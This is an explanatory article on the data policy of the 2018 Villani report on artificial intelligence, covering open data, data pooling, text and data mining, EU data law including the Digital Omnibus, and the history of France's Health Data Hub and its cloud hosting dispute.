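# The Villani Report's Data Policy: Data Commons, Sharing and European Data Sovereignty

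## What was the Villani report, and why did it put data first?

The Villani report is a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, gave to the French government in March 2018. Its title is *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, officially translated as *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. It covers research, employment, the environment, ethics and social inclusion, but its first and longest part proposes an economic policy built on data, which deals with who holds data, who may use it and under whose law.

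### The mission and the government's response

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report as a parliamentary mission, in which the French government asks a sitting member of parliament to study a question on its behalf. The mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. At a parliamentary hearing in December 2017, Villani said the Prime Minister had asked him to propose a strategy that would make France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI and spread the benefits across society instead of deepening inequality (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2017).

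The title page names six team members. Four came from the Conseil national du numérique, the French Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy. They included the council's secretary general, Yann Bonnet, and its head of legal affairs, Charly Berthet. The other two were Marc Schoenauer, a research director at Inria, the national computer science institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer from the defence procurement agency. By December the team had heard from about 250 people, mostly at round tables, and had opened an online consultation. It could also build on the recent *France IA* report, which the previous government had launched, and a recent parliamentary study by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot.

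The report has six parts and five annexes on particular fields (education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security). Besides data, Part 1 covers public procurement, labels to make French AI companies more visible, and the state's own use of AI. Villani said that Part 1's length did not make it more important than the rest, and that he intended its recommendations, especially those on data, to feed into the other parts.

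President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy at the event where the report was published, held at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018, which Cassard (2019) recounts in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*. The government would spend €1.5 billion on AI over the presidential term, including nearly €400 million on calls for projects and "breakthrough innovation" challenges, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). On data, the strategy promised to open public datasets, set up data-sharing platforms and define a framework for European sovereignty. Macron also announced a Health Data Hub, which the government later described to the Assemblée nationale as one of the strategy's strong points. He hoped to start a European debate on access to very large private databases for purposes of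 general interest, according to PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018), a news item from the next day.

Macron explained the economic reasoning in the speech by comparing datasets to networks, whose value grows faster than their size. The data of a single farm is worth very little, he said, but a database combining many operators' records could open up considerable prospects. The junior ministry for digital affairs (Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique) quoted this passage six months later in a press release, *Intelligence Artificielle* (2018).

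The research ministry wrote that the government's measures drew on the Villani report, but the report and the government's plan were developed side by side, so a measure that appears in both may have started in either. Villani told parliament on 5 April 2018 that he had extended the mission from four months to six because the subject was complex, and that the extra time had let his team work quite closely with the government before the announcement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The government decided the funding itself, as Villani had deliberately left cost figures out of his text. He noted that *France IA* had envisaged €1.5 billion over about ten years, and that the government was now promising the same sum within a single term.

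### Why machine learning needs data

In conventional programming, a person writes the rules a computer follows. In machine learning, engineers write a general procedure and give it examples. The procedure adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples, then applies the patterns it has found to new cases. Villani gave the example of self-driving cars, whose manufacturers expose the software to enormous numbers of driving scenarios, including improbable ones, instead of writing an instruction for every situation on the road.

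Those examples are the data, and results are worse when they are scarce. Villani pointed to machine translation, which worked much better from French into English than from French into Thai because matching French and Thai texts were much rarer.

Not all AI depends on examples in this way. At the December hearing, Villani distinguished three families of method. In expert systems, people write down causes and consequences they already understand. In statistical learning, software generalises from examples. In exploration, it tries out possibilities. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, first learned from expert games and then explored new moves. A second version used no human games and beat the first decisively.

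That worked because a computer can judge for itself whether a position in go is strong. Villani told the Assemblée nationale that medical diagnosis is different, since a program cannot work out for itself whether a patient will die. In April he made the same point about health and mobility, saying that biological reactions, local geography and driving habits vary too much for simulated cases to replace large sets of real ones.

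Raw data often has to be annotated, which means attaching a label that describes each item's content, for instance that a scan shows a tumour. Software that learns to detect tumours from examples needs the right label for each image it trains on. Villani called annotation tedious and said it took a lot of time, staff and money. Companies often split the work into tiny tasks and give them to large numbers of people through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. General applications can usually use public material. Translation tools, for example, use the multilingual documents of international organisations. But Villani wrote that collection and annotation were a strategic matter in industrial fields. The English text in AI for Humanity's *An Economic Policy Based on Data* recommends treating the means of collecting data as a financial and operational priority, before anyone knows which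 applications will result.

### Personal data, open data and commons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, two months after the report, governs the collection, storage and use of personal data only. Personal data is any information about a natural person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so readings from a factory machine normally fall outside the regulation.

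The GDPR gives people the right to know what an organisation does with their data, to see and correct that data, to object, and to retrieve data they have supplied, which is known as portability. It restricts automated decisions with serious consequences, such as those on credit, when no human supervises them. It also applies to companies outside the EU that target European residents, and an infringement can cost a company between 2 and 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

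Open data and data commons are categories based on the terms on which people may use data, whatever it is about. Open data is data that its holder publishes for anyone to reuse, usually free of charge. France had pursued this for public bodies for several years, notably through the Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016. In a data commons, a community shares the data and sets the rules. Villani's definitions of a commons were not quite consistent. His summary defines it as a resource whose use and governance a community defines, while a footnote to Part 1 defines it as one whose use and governance are common to everybody. The difference matters in practice because a community can exclude outsiders. The narrower definition fits better with his later proposals for companies in the same sector.

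### The diagnosis

Villani began by describing an international race in AI. In July 2017 China had published a plan for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030, in response to years of heavy American investment. He thought France and Europe were well placed, with strong research, specialised start-ups, very large databases and a market of almost 500 million consumers. But data was the raw material of current AI, and the digital giants had a large head start in it.

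He described two imbalances. One was between a handful of companies and everybody else. He counted Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft on the American side, plus IBM for AI, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi on the Chinese side. These companies owed their dominance to collecting and exploiting data. Other businesses and public administrations faced a threat to their long-term survival.

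The other imbalance, which Villani derived from the first, was between Europe and the United States. He cited a study by the Castex Chair of Cyberstrategy, a French research group, which found that American platforms received nearly 80 per cent of visits to the 25 most popular sites in France over one month. He took this share of visits as a sign of where users' data was going. He saw Europe as an exception, since Russia and China captured most of their own users' data. He attributed their success largely to governments that had set out to build national champions through aggressive trade policy, public purchasing, investment and direct support.

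He concluded from this that countries leading in AI would take much of the value of the systems they transformed and would also control those systems, at the expense of other countries' independence. In France, he saw the beginnings of this dependence in an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry and in the domestic intelligence service's use of software from the American company Palantir.

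Villani described the danger as becoming a "digital colony", a phrase he took from a 2013 parliamentary report by Catherine Morin-Desailly on the European Union's place in the digital world. In his introduction, he wrote that France and Europe could in many respects already pass for digital colonies, but in Part 1 he treated this as a future that an ambitious data policy could still prevent.

Villani thought it preventable because the large platforms had won only the first contest, over personal data. The second would be over sector data, the records that arise from work in a particular field such as health care or transport, and he believed France and Europe could set themselves apart there.

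He wanted the state to concentrate on four sectors: health, transport and mobility, the environment, and defence and security. He thought all four raised major questions of public interest, needed a strong push from the state, and could hold the attention of public and private bodies over time. He aimed to avoid spreading money too thinly and to tie AI to goals that people would recognise as important even without AI, such as early detection of disease or zero-emission urban transport. The report covered education and agriculture in separate annexes but did not make them priorities.

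The data policy followed from this. Its official English wording, in AI for Humanity, is "an aggressive policy aimed at promoting data access", as well as circulation and sharing. The policy was to open public data faster, encourage companies to pool theirs through incentives, make opening data compulsory in certain cases, provide shared platforms for the priority sectors, and be firm about data leaving the EU.

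Villani also qualified this diagnosis. He wrote that learning from data was far from the only route to AI, although it was the most widely used, the fastest-growing and the most fiercely contested. A smaller dataset could, in his view, give strong results when combined with a suitable model. He also argued that Europe did not necessarily need a "European Google", because the countries ahead of it had developed in very different ways.

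Villani also saw Europe's high data protection standards as a strategic opportunity, disagreeing with those who considered them a handicap. He thought they might even set European AI apart from the competition. He argued that if the GDPR had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably not have entered the European market so easily, and the time they needed to adapt could have allowed European companies to build competitive services. In December he had already called the regulation a good thing because it would strengthen public trust in the long run, while warning against adding to the burden of European rules.

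### How Villani argued the case in parliament

On 5 April 2018, a week after the launch, Villani presented the report to members of both houses. He named three keywords that ran through all six parts: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. He said the two most urgent struggles were probably those for human talent and for access to large databases.

Marie-Noëlle Battistel, a deputy, told Villani that the report covered data at length but seemed less developed on technology and software, which she considered essential. He replied that algorithms circulate through a worldwide community, so the sharpest competition lay elsewhere, because most of the added value in AI came from being able to use data and run experiments. He recalled a study that a witness had shown the mission, on AI in medical treatment, in which the results depended much more on the quality of the database than on that of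 the algorithm. He cited this single study from memory and did not name it, but it was the most direct evidence he offered that day for putting data first.

A member of the public asked online whether mass access to data contradicted the new European rules. Villani accepted that there was a tension, since anyone who wants no risk of disclosure will share nothing. But he told the Assemblée nationale that one person's medical file has very little value until it is compared with many others. He said that rates of sharing for health data were very good at the time, but would collapse if people lost trust.

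Villani therefore put protection first, treating the GDPR as the safeguard that makes bolder uses of data possible. Encouraging companies and public bodies to share data came second. He said data in the four priority sectors would stay in separate silos unless the state gave its holders a reason to share.

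## How did the report propose to open and pool data?

Villani proposed four ways to open and pool data: opening public data faster, encouraging companies to pool theirs, compelling them to open certain datasets, and creating a copyright exception to allow automated analysis of texts that researchers, and perhaps others, could already read lawfully. The EU has since legislated on all four, but some of those reforms were in progress before the report was published in March 2018, so the report did not prompt them.

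### Public data

Villani gave priority to opening public datasets that matter to AI. His most specific request was for the state to publish its environmental data by 2019, covering weather, farming, transport, energy, biodiversity, climate, waste, land registration and the energy performance of buildings. The environment ministry had already drawn up an inventory of its databases. Villani wanted the ministry to speed up this work and link it to the data policies of other ministries, such as agriculture, housing and health.

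Villani cited OpenSolarMap as proof that very ordinary records can be valuable. The project looks for roofs suited to solar panels. It started with land registry data, then added satellite images and contributions from volunteers. He expected similar results in home renovation, flood and pollution forecasting, and weather forecasting that doesn't use the usual differential equations.

The main legal change was the EU's Open Data Directive of June 2019. The Commission had announced a revision of the EU's rules on public data before the report appeared, and Villani treated it as a chance to open data faster. The directive created a category of "high-value datasets" in six fields: geography, environment, weather, statistics, companies and mobility. A Commission regulation lists the datasets. Since June 2024, public bodies have had to offer them free of charge, in machine-readable form, and generally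 through an interface that lets programs fetch them automatically.

The list covers much of what Villani asked for, but it came five years after his deadline. Météo-France, the national weather service, made its public data free only in January 2024.

### Voluntary pooling

Several organisations can use the same data without using it up, copying it costs little, and the company that collects it is often not the one best placed to profit from it. Despite these economic reasons for sharing, most companies did not share. Villani cited a 2017 EU-funded study by Hofheinz and Osimo in which about 90 per cent of the companies surveyed said they shared no data with other companies. A 2012 Economist Intelligence Unit poll suggested that the problem starts within companies, as 60 per cent said that barriers between their own departments were the main obstacle to using data on a large scale.

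Villani's main example of why rivals might still share data was driverless cars. Each manufacturer was training its software on its own driving data. It had to collect data all year to cover changes in the weather, and each set of driving scenarios applied to only one region, because roads and driving habits differ between Paris, Mumbai, New York and Hong Kong. Villani concluded that no manufacturer, however advanced, could anticipate every situation alone.

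Villani cited a safety target of fewer than one serious failure per 100 million hours of driving. A test fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need more than eleven years to cover that many hours once, and the result would provide little evidence about places where the cars had not been. He also argued that if manufacturers shared at least some of their scenarios, a company facing a lawsuit could show that it had tested its car against the state of the art rather than a private list.

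The argument is weakest for the manufacturer in the lead, since its test data is part of its advantage. Villani's measures for this route were mild, and none of them would have forced such a company to take part:

- The state would act as a trusted third party between companies that wanted to share but did not know how. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate, working with the data protection authority (CNIL), would write a guide to good practice and model contracts.
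- A "data forum" would bring large holders of data together with start-ups that could use it, and would show off examples that had worked.
- Private foundations with public-interest status would govern some shared datasets over the long term, because companies that pool data often neglect the question of who decides what.

The foundations come closest to a data commons in the narrower sense, where a community sets the rules. Villani's working model was La Fabrique des Mobilités, a French accelerator for transport projects. Anyone who takes data from its shared pool has to add to it, and the accelerator can give participants different levels of access according to who they are and what they contribute. This reciprocity rule deals well with free riders but does less to limit the advantage of very large companies, which may have more to contribute than anybody else. Villani wanted to build such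 arrangements into the platforms for the four priority sectors.

He also cited companies that had begun sharing data voluntarily. Uber had started publishing traffic data for Paris in October 2017, and Airbnb had opened a portal with statistics on its rentals. He noted that both firms were trying to win over local authorities and kept control over what they released.

Later EU law adopted parts of this programme, though there is no evidence that it did so because of the report. The Data Act, a December 2023 regulation on access to data, requires the Commission to draw up non-binding model contract terms. The role of trusted third party went largely to private firms. The Data Governance Act of 2022 regulates "data intermediation services", which connect holders and users of data and may not use the data for their own purposes. Villani had praised one such French company, Dawex, which helps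 firms settle the duration, territory and permitted uses of a data licence.

It is hard to tell whether companies now share more data, because there seems to be no later survey directly comparable with the 90 per cent figure. Indirect evidence suggests slow growth, at least in sharing through intermediaries. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating text from June 2026, still calls intermediation an emerging market and refers to an evaluation that found the rules too strict for providers to reach a sustainable financial model. This evidence does not cover companies that exchange data directly under private contracts.

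### General-interest data

The third route was to require companies to share data when they would not do so by choice. French law already did this in a few cases. The Law for a Digital Republic covered companies running public services under concession, the operators of gas and electricity distribution networks, and data needed for official statistics. Two laws of August 2015, on economic growth and on the energy transition, imposed similar duties for certain data. Villani wanted to go further to support AI, and had to decide whether to propose one rule for the whole economy.

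An official mission led by Laurent Cytermann had examined that question in September 2015 and advised caution. It saw no way to write criteria of general interest that would work in every sector, and it had to weigh any obligation against the freedom to run a business. It also feared that compulsory opening could stifle new services, disrupt markets that were still forming and mainly benefit the large internet companies.

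Villani accepted these reservations and added that AI develops differently in each sector, with different data and problems, so a uniform rule would fit it badly. He called a general regime neither entirely possible nor entirely desirable. But he conceded that a general approach could help prevent incompatible sector rules, since resistance to opening data varies from one field to another.

Most of the people Villani's mission heard favoured opening datasets gradually, case by case. Villani wrote that data could be opened to the state alone, for instance to supply a public data platform, or to everyone, including other companies. Lawmakers would choose between these options after considering the effect on the finances and competitive position of the company holding the data, and the cost of building an interface or anonymising personal data.

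His table of possible uses includes the location and speed of ride-hailing cars, which a city could use to manage traffic and predict congestion. It also lists household readings from Linky, the French smart electricity meter, which could improve consumption forecasts and help smooth peaks in demand. The degree of opening matters for the Linky data because household readings reveal when people are at home and are personal data under the GDPR, so nobody could simply publish them. Traffic speeds averaged over many cars raise far less difficulty.

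France stayed with sector rules. Its mobility law of December 2019, for example, requires transport operators to open certain travel data. In 2020 the government asked another deputy, Éric Bothorel, to review data policy. In his report that December, Bothorel returned to general-interest data, and he too started from dialogue and incentives in each sector. The Prime Minister's circular of April 2021, which followed his report, dealt mostly with the state's own data. It required ministries to appoint data administrators and publish plans for opening data and source code.

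The EU adopted a general rule in the Data Act, but it applies only under narrow conditions. Since September 2025, public bodies in any member state have been able to demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". This matches the more limited of Villani's two degrees, because the public bodies may not release the data for general re-use.

Exceptional need means either a public emergency or a specific public-interest task provided for by law, such as official statistics. The second form covers only non-personal data. Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* points out that it also has a high threshold, because the public body must first have tried every other means of getting the data, including buying it at market rates. Neither form was designed for training AI, which was Villani's reason for wanting the data.

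### Text and data mining

Text and data mining finds patterns across more documents than anyone could read. Villani mentioned using it to detect faint signals scattered across many papers and to analyse reports on failed experiments. The software normally has to copy the texts first, which creates a legal difficulty. A researcher whose university had paid for access to a publisher's articles could read them, but still needed the publisher's explicit permission to copy the database for analysis.

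Villani listed seven countries that had changed their laws to allow such copying by researchers: Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Estonia. France had created an exception for public research in 2016, but the government had not issued the decree needed for it to take effect. Villani wanted researchers to benefit from the exception at once, without waiting for the EU copyright reform then under negotiation.

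He left open whether the exception should cover only non-commercial science and asked for a broad consultation, though he seems to have favoured a wider rule. He gave the example of an investigative journalist who wants to analyse many websites by machine. The journalist may lawfully read them all, but has to follow each site's licence or negotiate with each one before analysing them.

The EU's copyright directive of April 2019 created two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and a contract cannot take this right away. Article 4 lets anyone mine such works for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable.

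France wrote both into its law in November 2021. Villani's journalist can therefore work without negotiating, except on sites that have opted out. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that train large AI models on web pages to have a policy for respecting the same opt-out.

### Does opened data mainly help the dominant platforms?

Cytermann's last worry applies to all four routes and concerns the policy's main aim, which was to reduce the lead of a few companies. Free data is available to everyone, but a company with more computers, engineers and data of its own will get more out of the same file than a start-up can.

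Weather forecasting has since provided a good test of this objection. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts publishes ERA5, a free reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. In 2022 Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind presented AI forecasting models trained on it. The companies did move first, as the objection held, but the European centre learned from their models and has run its own AI model operationally since February 2025. The open data therefore also served the public body that had produced it.

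A related objection is that a company has less reason to collect data if the law may make it share that data with competitors. Villani told lawmakers to take particular care not to discourage data collection or new business models. His case-by-case method and the option of giving data to the state alone were largely responses to this objection.

Villani's approach to the dominant platforms depended on the type of data. He wanted France to be careful with data on buildings and their energy efficiency, because foreign platforms might use it to take control of the renovation market, as platforms had done elsewhere. He preferred to release this data within sector-specific challenges, hoping that European service companies would emerge.

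Villani also worried that insurers could use farm data to adjust premiums, that traders could use it to speculate on agricultural markets, and that dominant firms could capture most of its value. Equipment makers, nearly all foreign, were already imposing their own data clauses on farmers. Villani proposed support for farmers who negotiate these terms collectively, and cited a charter that the American Farm Bureau had obtained. He also suggested a single access point for farm datasets and a cloud service where farmers could control who sees their records. But he warned the sector's cooperatives and technical institutes that hoarding data out of fear of foreign competitors could hold back French innovation.

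These precautions are sensible, but most of them work by making data less open. Reciprocity and selective access suit a commons but not open data, where no one controls access. As COMMUNIA's *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) sets out, the Open Data Directive requires licence conditions that do not discriminate between users and generally limits charges to the marginal cost of supplying the data. A French ministry that publishes building data under these rules cannot reserve it for European firms.

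The Data Act took a different approach to machines such as tractors. It gives the user of a connected product a right to the data it generates, and a right to have the manufacturer pass that data to a company of the user's choice. A farmer therefore no longer depends entirely on the tractor maker's contract. The chosen company cannot be one of the very large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under its competition rules for digital markets, so those platforms cannot use this right to build up their own stocks of data.

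### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed to rewrite much of this law on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would merge the Open Data Directive, the Data Governance Act and a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data into the Data Act. It would not amend the copyright directive, so the exceptions for text and data mining would stay as they are.

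The proposal would restrict access to general-interest data the most. It removes the non-emergency form of exceptional need, so public bodies could demand company data only in connection with a public emergency. In its June draft, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, kept this change and defined the remaining cases more tightly. "Responding" to an emergency means that it is under way and that the authorities have officially established it. "Recovery" covers measures taken after they have declared it over. The stated purpose is to spare companies unclear or overly broad requests.

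A city could not use this rule to get ride-hailing data for everyday traffic management, as in Villani's table. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that limiting access to emergencies may make the mechanism ineffective for other public-interest uses. The non-emergency form was already hard to use, so the loss is smaller than it looks, but the limit would close the only general route of this kind in EU law.

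The Commission's proposal responds to the objection about dominant platforms by letting public bodies set special conditions and higher charges for very large companies that use public data. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and open access, argues that such conditions weaken the principle that public data is open by default. Both sides have a point, but a fee may do little to restrain a large platform that can easily afford it, and every extra condition gives public bodies another reason to hesitate before publishing.

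The package would also relax the rules for pooling data. Data intermediaries could choose whether to register, and could sell additional services without setting up a separate legal entity. But manufacturers would gain a new ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets if they can show a high risk that the secrets will reach parties in countries with weaker protection.

The most contested part concerns personal data and AI. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Commission wanted to take pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, out of the GDPR's scope. The governments rejected that change to the definition of personal data, but would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where the companies have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object.

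None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) summarises the joint draft that the Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published in June, which contains new rules on data intermediation and more oversight under the Data Act.

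Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps there were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects the Parliament's position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. EU leaders had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. Until there is one, the Open Data Directive and the Data Act's wider rule on exceptional need remain in force.

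## How were sector data platforms to work, and what became of the health platform?

After a company or public body has opened its data, a start-up still has to find it, get permission to use it and process it somewhere. Villani proposed a sector platform for each of his four priority fields to bring these steps together. The state went furthest in health, where a dispute over the American host of its platform, the Health Data Hub, lasted years.

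### The design

Villani used "platform" to mean any service that connects users with what other parties supply. He gave the example of voice assistants. Google and Amazon provide the home device, the computing behind it and free development kits, and other companies write new functions for customers who already own the device.

Villani wanted a public version of this for each sector. Each platform would gather existing data and organise the collection of more, for instance through sensors. It would also supply computing power and AI software. A company could develop a product there, test it with real users and sell it across the country without rebuilding it for another system.

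Testing would take place in "innovation sandboxes", where the authorities would temporarily lift certain rules and help companies comply with the rest. Each applicant would submit a single file, and the official English text in AI for Humanity sets "a 3-month 'silence means consent' deadline".

Villani set three conditions for success:

- Access would differ between users, and each would get only what their purpose required. Most would query the data through a programming interface and only some would receive the data itself.
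- The platform would use open-source software and open hardware wherever possible, so that no supplier could lock it in.
- The platform would have each sector's legal constraints built in, such as the management of consent. Companies would then have a pre-approved set of tools and would not need to develop their own.

He thought the state had to move first because digital markets tend to have a single winner. If the state did not create the intermediary, a private company would do so and take most of the value. This argument is stronger for transport than for health, because a private company can build a dominant stock of driving data on its own but can't obtain the nation's reimbursement records without the state's permission.

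### The European mobility platform

Villani thought health, defence and energy needed national platforms first, because laws differed too much between member states. A transport platform could start at European level. An agency for breakthrough innovation would fund research, and pooling platforms would help companies turn it into products.

For driverless cars, Villani envisaged a platform that brought together car makers, their suppliers, road operators, telecoms networks, AI companies and public bodies, perhaps from France, Germany and Italy. They would share data, invest jointly and run trials on sites like the cross-border one between Metz and Merzig. For low-carbon transport, a similar platform would combine data on vehicles, energy, roads and travel apps. Both could draw on transport.data.gouv.fr, the French open data site for transport, and on the national access points that an EU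 regulation of May 2017 required.

No single platform of this kind seems to have followed. In November 2023, the European Commission instead set out plans for a common mobility data space, which links existing services through shared rules and leaves the data with its holders. Germany's Mobility Data Space and France's EONA-X work similarly. Neither is built around the shared driving scenarios and test sites Villani had in mind.

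### Why the existing health database was not enough

In 2018, France already had a national health database, the SNDS, which combined insurance reimbursements, hospital activity records and medical causes of death. It covered 99 per cent of the population and held 20 billion lines. Researchers could use it to detect side effects of drugs, study how patients use medical devices or find people eligible for a clinical trial.

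Villani nevertheless found it ill-suited to AI, for three reasons. The ban on re-identifying patients limited what researchers could do with the records, but training depends on good data and on following patients through their care. Applicants had to state their purposes and methods in advance, but AI researchers often explore data before they know what they will find. And the system's designers had built it to pay bills, so researchers had to rework the records heavily to turn a list of payments into a patient's history.

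Only the last of these is a technical problem, since the other two are privacy protections. The GDPR itself requires organisations to specify why they process personal data. A new platform could therefore make the work easier but could not remove the constraint.

Villani proposed a platform that would start with the SNDS records, add genomic, clinical and hospital data, and eventually replace the core of the SNDS. The state would decide on access based on the applicant, the purpose and whether the project was research or a commercial service. The single file and the three-month rule would also apply, and an independent mediator could hear disputes over access to the sandbox. He also wanted hospitals to offer clearer access to their databases, run competitions on them and possibly charge for some services.

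### How the Health Data Hub came about

The Health Data Hub's *Bilan 2022 et programme de travail 2023* (2023) describes the hub as created following the Villani report. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026), its interim director, Laurent Vilboeuf, instead traced it in March 2026 to a 2019 report on AI and health data by Villani and the senator Gérard Longuet. But Macron had already announced the hub in March 2018, so the 2019 report cannot have been the starting point. The first Villani report may not have been either, since the government drew up its plan alongside it.

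The health law of 24 July 2019 created the hub under its French name, Plateforme des données de santé. It is a public body with 56 members, including the state, insurance funds, hospitals, research institutes, patients' groups and companies. According to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the hub had more than 110 staff in 2025 and received €20.6 million from the health insurance budget.

The hub helps applicants with the paperwork, copies partner databases, provides a secure place to analyse them and runs calls for projects. It does not offer the last stage of Villani's design, where a company would put its finished product on the market through the same platform.

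Ministerial orders of 2022 and 2025 list 22 partner databases for the hub to copy, on subjects such as rare diseases, emergency visits and metastatic breast cancer. The hub's main gap is the SNDS itself. The national health insurance fund (Cnam) still holds the main SNDS database and extracts data for each project separately. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that the SNDS data was not in the hub because the hub lacked a sufficiently secure host, and called this a problem.

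### Projects and access times

The hub supported 233 projects in 2025, 74 of them new. Hospitals took part in 140 projects and companies in just under 60. One study combined SNDS records with environmental data and found higher risks of childhood asthma and premature birth near industrial sites. In an AI competition, nearly 250 teams trained models to classify white blood cells, and the winning models exceeded 93 per cent accuracy. The hub has published the images and the models.

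Researchers who want to use personal health data follow one of two main routes. They need no individual authorisation if their project fits a standard method that the CNIL has approved. In 2025, 2,479 projects registered under these simplified procedures. Otherwise, researchers apply through the hub to an ethics and scientific committee, and then to the CNIL. The hub received 301 applications for this route and passed 248 to the committee.

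The law sets a deadline for each step of the full route. The hub has seven days to forward a complete file, the committee has one month and the CNIL has two. If the committee or the CNIL misses its deadline, the applicant can treat the silence as approval. The total is just over three months, very close to Villani's proposal, but it rises to more than six months if the committee and the CNIL each use their power to extend their deadline once.

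These deadlines do not cover the whole wait. After authorisation, the applicant still has to sign an agreement on the terms of access, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quels enjeux pour l'Assurance maladie* reports that people often criticise how long this takes. Then somebody has to prepare and extract the data. Cnam has handled far more requests than before, with the number of projects that obtained health data rising from 27 in 2018 to 165 in 2022. But Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Partage des données peut encore mieux faire* reports that the hub's first director, Stéphanie Combes, said access still took too long in France. Vilboeuf still called the delays excessive in March 2026.

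### Official assessments

Bothorel, Combes and Vedel (2020) supported the general model in their review of data policy, *Pour une politique publique de la donnée*. They called France's nine data hubs indispensable but said the hubs had to be able to work together. They favoured letting researchers analyse sensitive data on a secure server without taking a copy away, which is how the Health Data Hub operates. Combes was running the Health Data Hub at the time, so this was not an independent judgement.

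The government commissioned a further review of health data in 2023. The review, *Fédérer les acteurs de l'écosystème* (Marchand-Arvier, Allassonnière and colleagues, 2023), made 37 recommendations. According to a summary by Snitem, which represents the medical device industry, these included redefining the hub's missions and position, strengthening its political direction and lightening regulation (*Trente-sept recommandations « pour une stratégie ambitieuse »*, 2024).

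At the March 2026 hearing, the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain quoted the harshest figure, from the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. It estimated that the hub had returned about €500,000 on its investment, against an expected €54 million. Vilboeuf replied that the hub had supplied very different figures. He also argued that it is hard to prove that a particular study avoided a treatment or saved a life. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but he himself counted only about thirty finished projects that had produced advances, more than six years after the hub's creation.

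Hospitals have meanwhile built their own data warehouses, in line with Villani's proposal that they open up their databases. The state has put €75 million into these warehouses. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the Cour des comptes acknowledged progress in November 2026 but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete.

### The dispute over Microsoft

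The health ministry's statistics department began the prototype on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2019, and the hub took over the arrangement. France had chosen Microsoft without a competitive tender, according to PYMNTS. Critics objected to the lack of a tender and to the risk that American authorities could use US law to demand data from an American company, even data stored in Europe.

The Health Data Hub said it needed very high security and computing capacity that could expand and shrink with demand, and that French and European providers could not yet offer both. It also said it could change host, and it had already examined how to do so in its *Présentation de l'étude de réversibilité* (2019).

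In June 2020, opponents including free-software companies and health professionals asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the project. The judge refused, but ordered the hub to give the CNIL more information about how it pseudonymised the data. In July, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement on data transfers to the United States. The CNIL then told the Conseil d'État that the hub should use a host not subject to American law.

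On 13 October 2020, the Conseil d'État accepted that it could not entirely rule out that the American authorities might demand the data. It declined to suspend the hub, because the risk was hypothetical and the data was useful in the Covid-19 epidemic, but it required further safeguards under the CNIL's supervision. The following month, the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to end the arrangement with Microsoft within two years, but the government missed that deadline by a wide margin.

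The CNIL would not approve a permanent transfer of the full SNDS to Microsoft's servers, but in *Délibération 2023-146 du 21 décembre 2023* (2023) it authorised a smaller project on Azure for three years. This project is a warehouse of records from partner hospitals, covering patients admitted from 2022 onwards, with data going back to 2018. The CNIL regretted that no European provider could meet the need in time. In March 2024, the Conseil d'État again declined to suspend the project.

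Parliament then tightened the rules with the SREN law of May 2024 on the digital sphere, which requires state bodies with particularly sensitive data, including the hub, to use a cloud that protects it from access under foreign law. The government first planned to move in two stages, starting with a temporary copy of Cnam's system. The hub launched a tender for the copy in July 2025, and ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* gave summer 2026 as the target. By the end of the year, the expected date for the first extraction had slipped to May 2027.

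In February 2026, the government dropped the temporary system. A working group had found that the hub could move straight to a complete new platform in about the same time and at lower cost. Eight providers made offers based on a list of more than 350 technical requirements. None met every requirement, but the hub judged that it could work around the gaps. On 23 April, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French company.

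Scaleway held the certification that France requires for hosting health data. It did not yet have SecNumCloud, a stricter French qualification that includes protection from foreign law, but it had a credible plan to obtain it, according to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*. The choice therefore ended the dependence on an American company in principle, but the new host's protection from foreign law was not yet certified.

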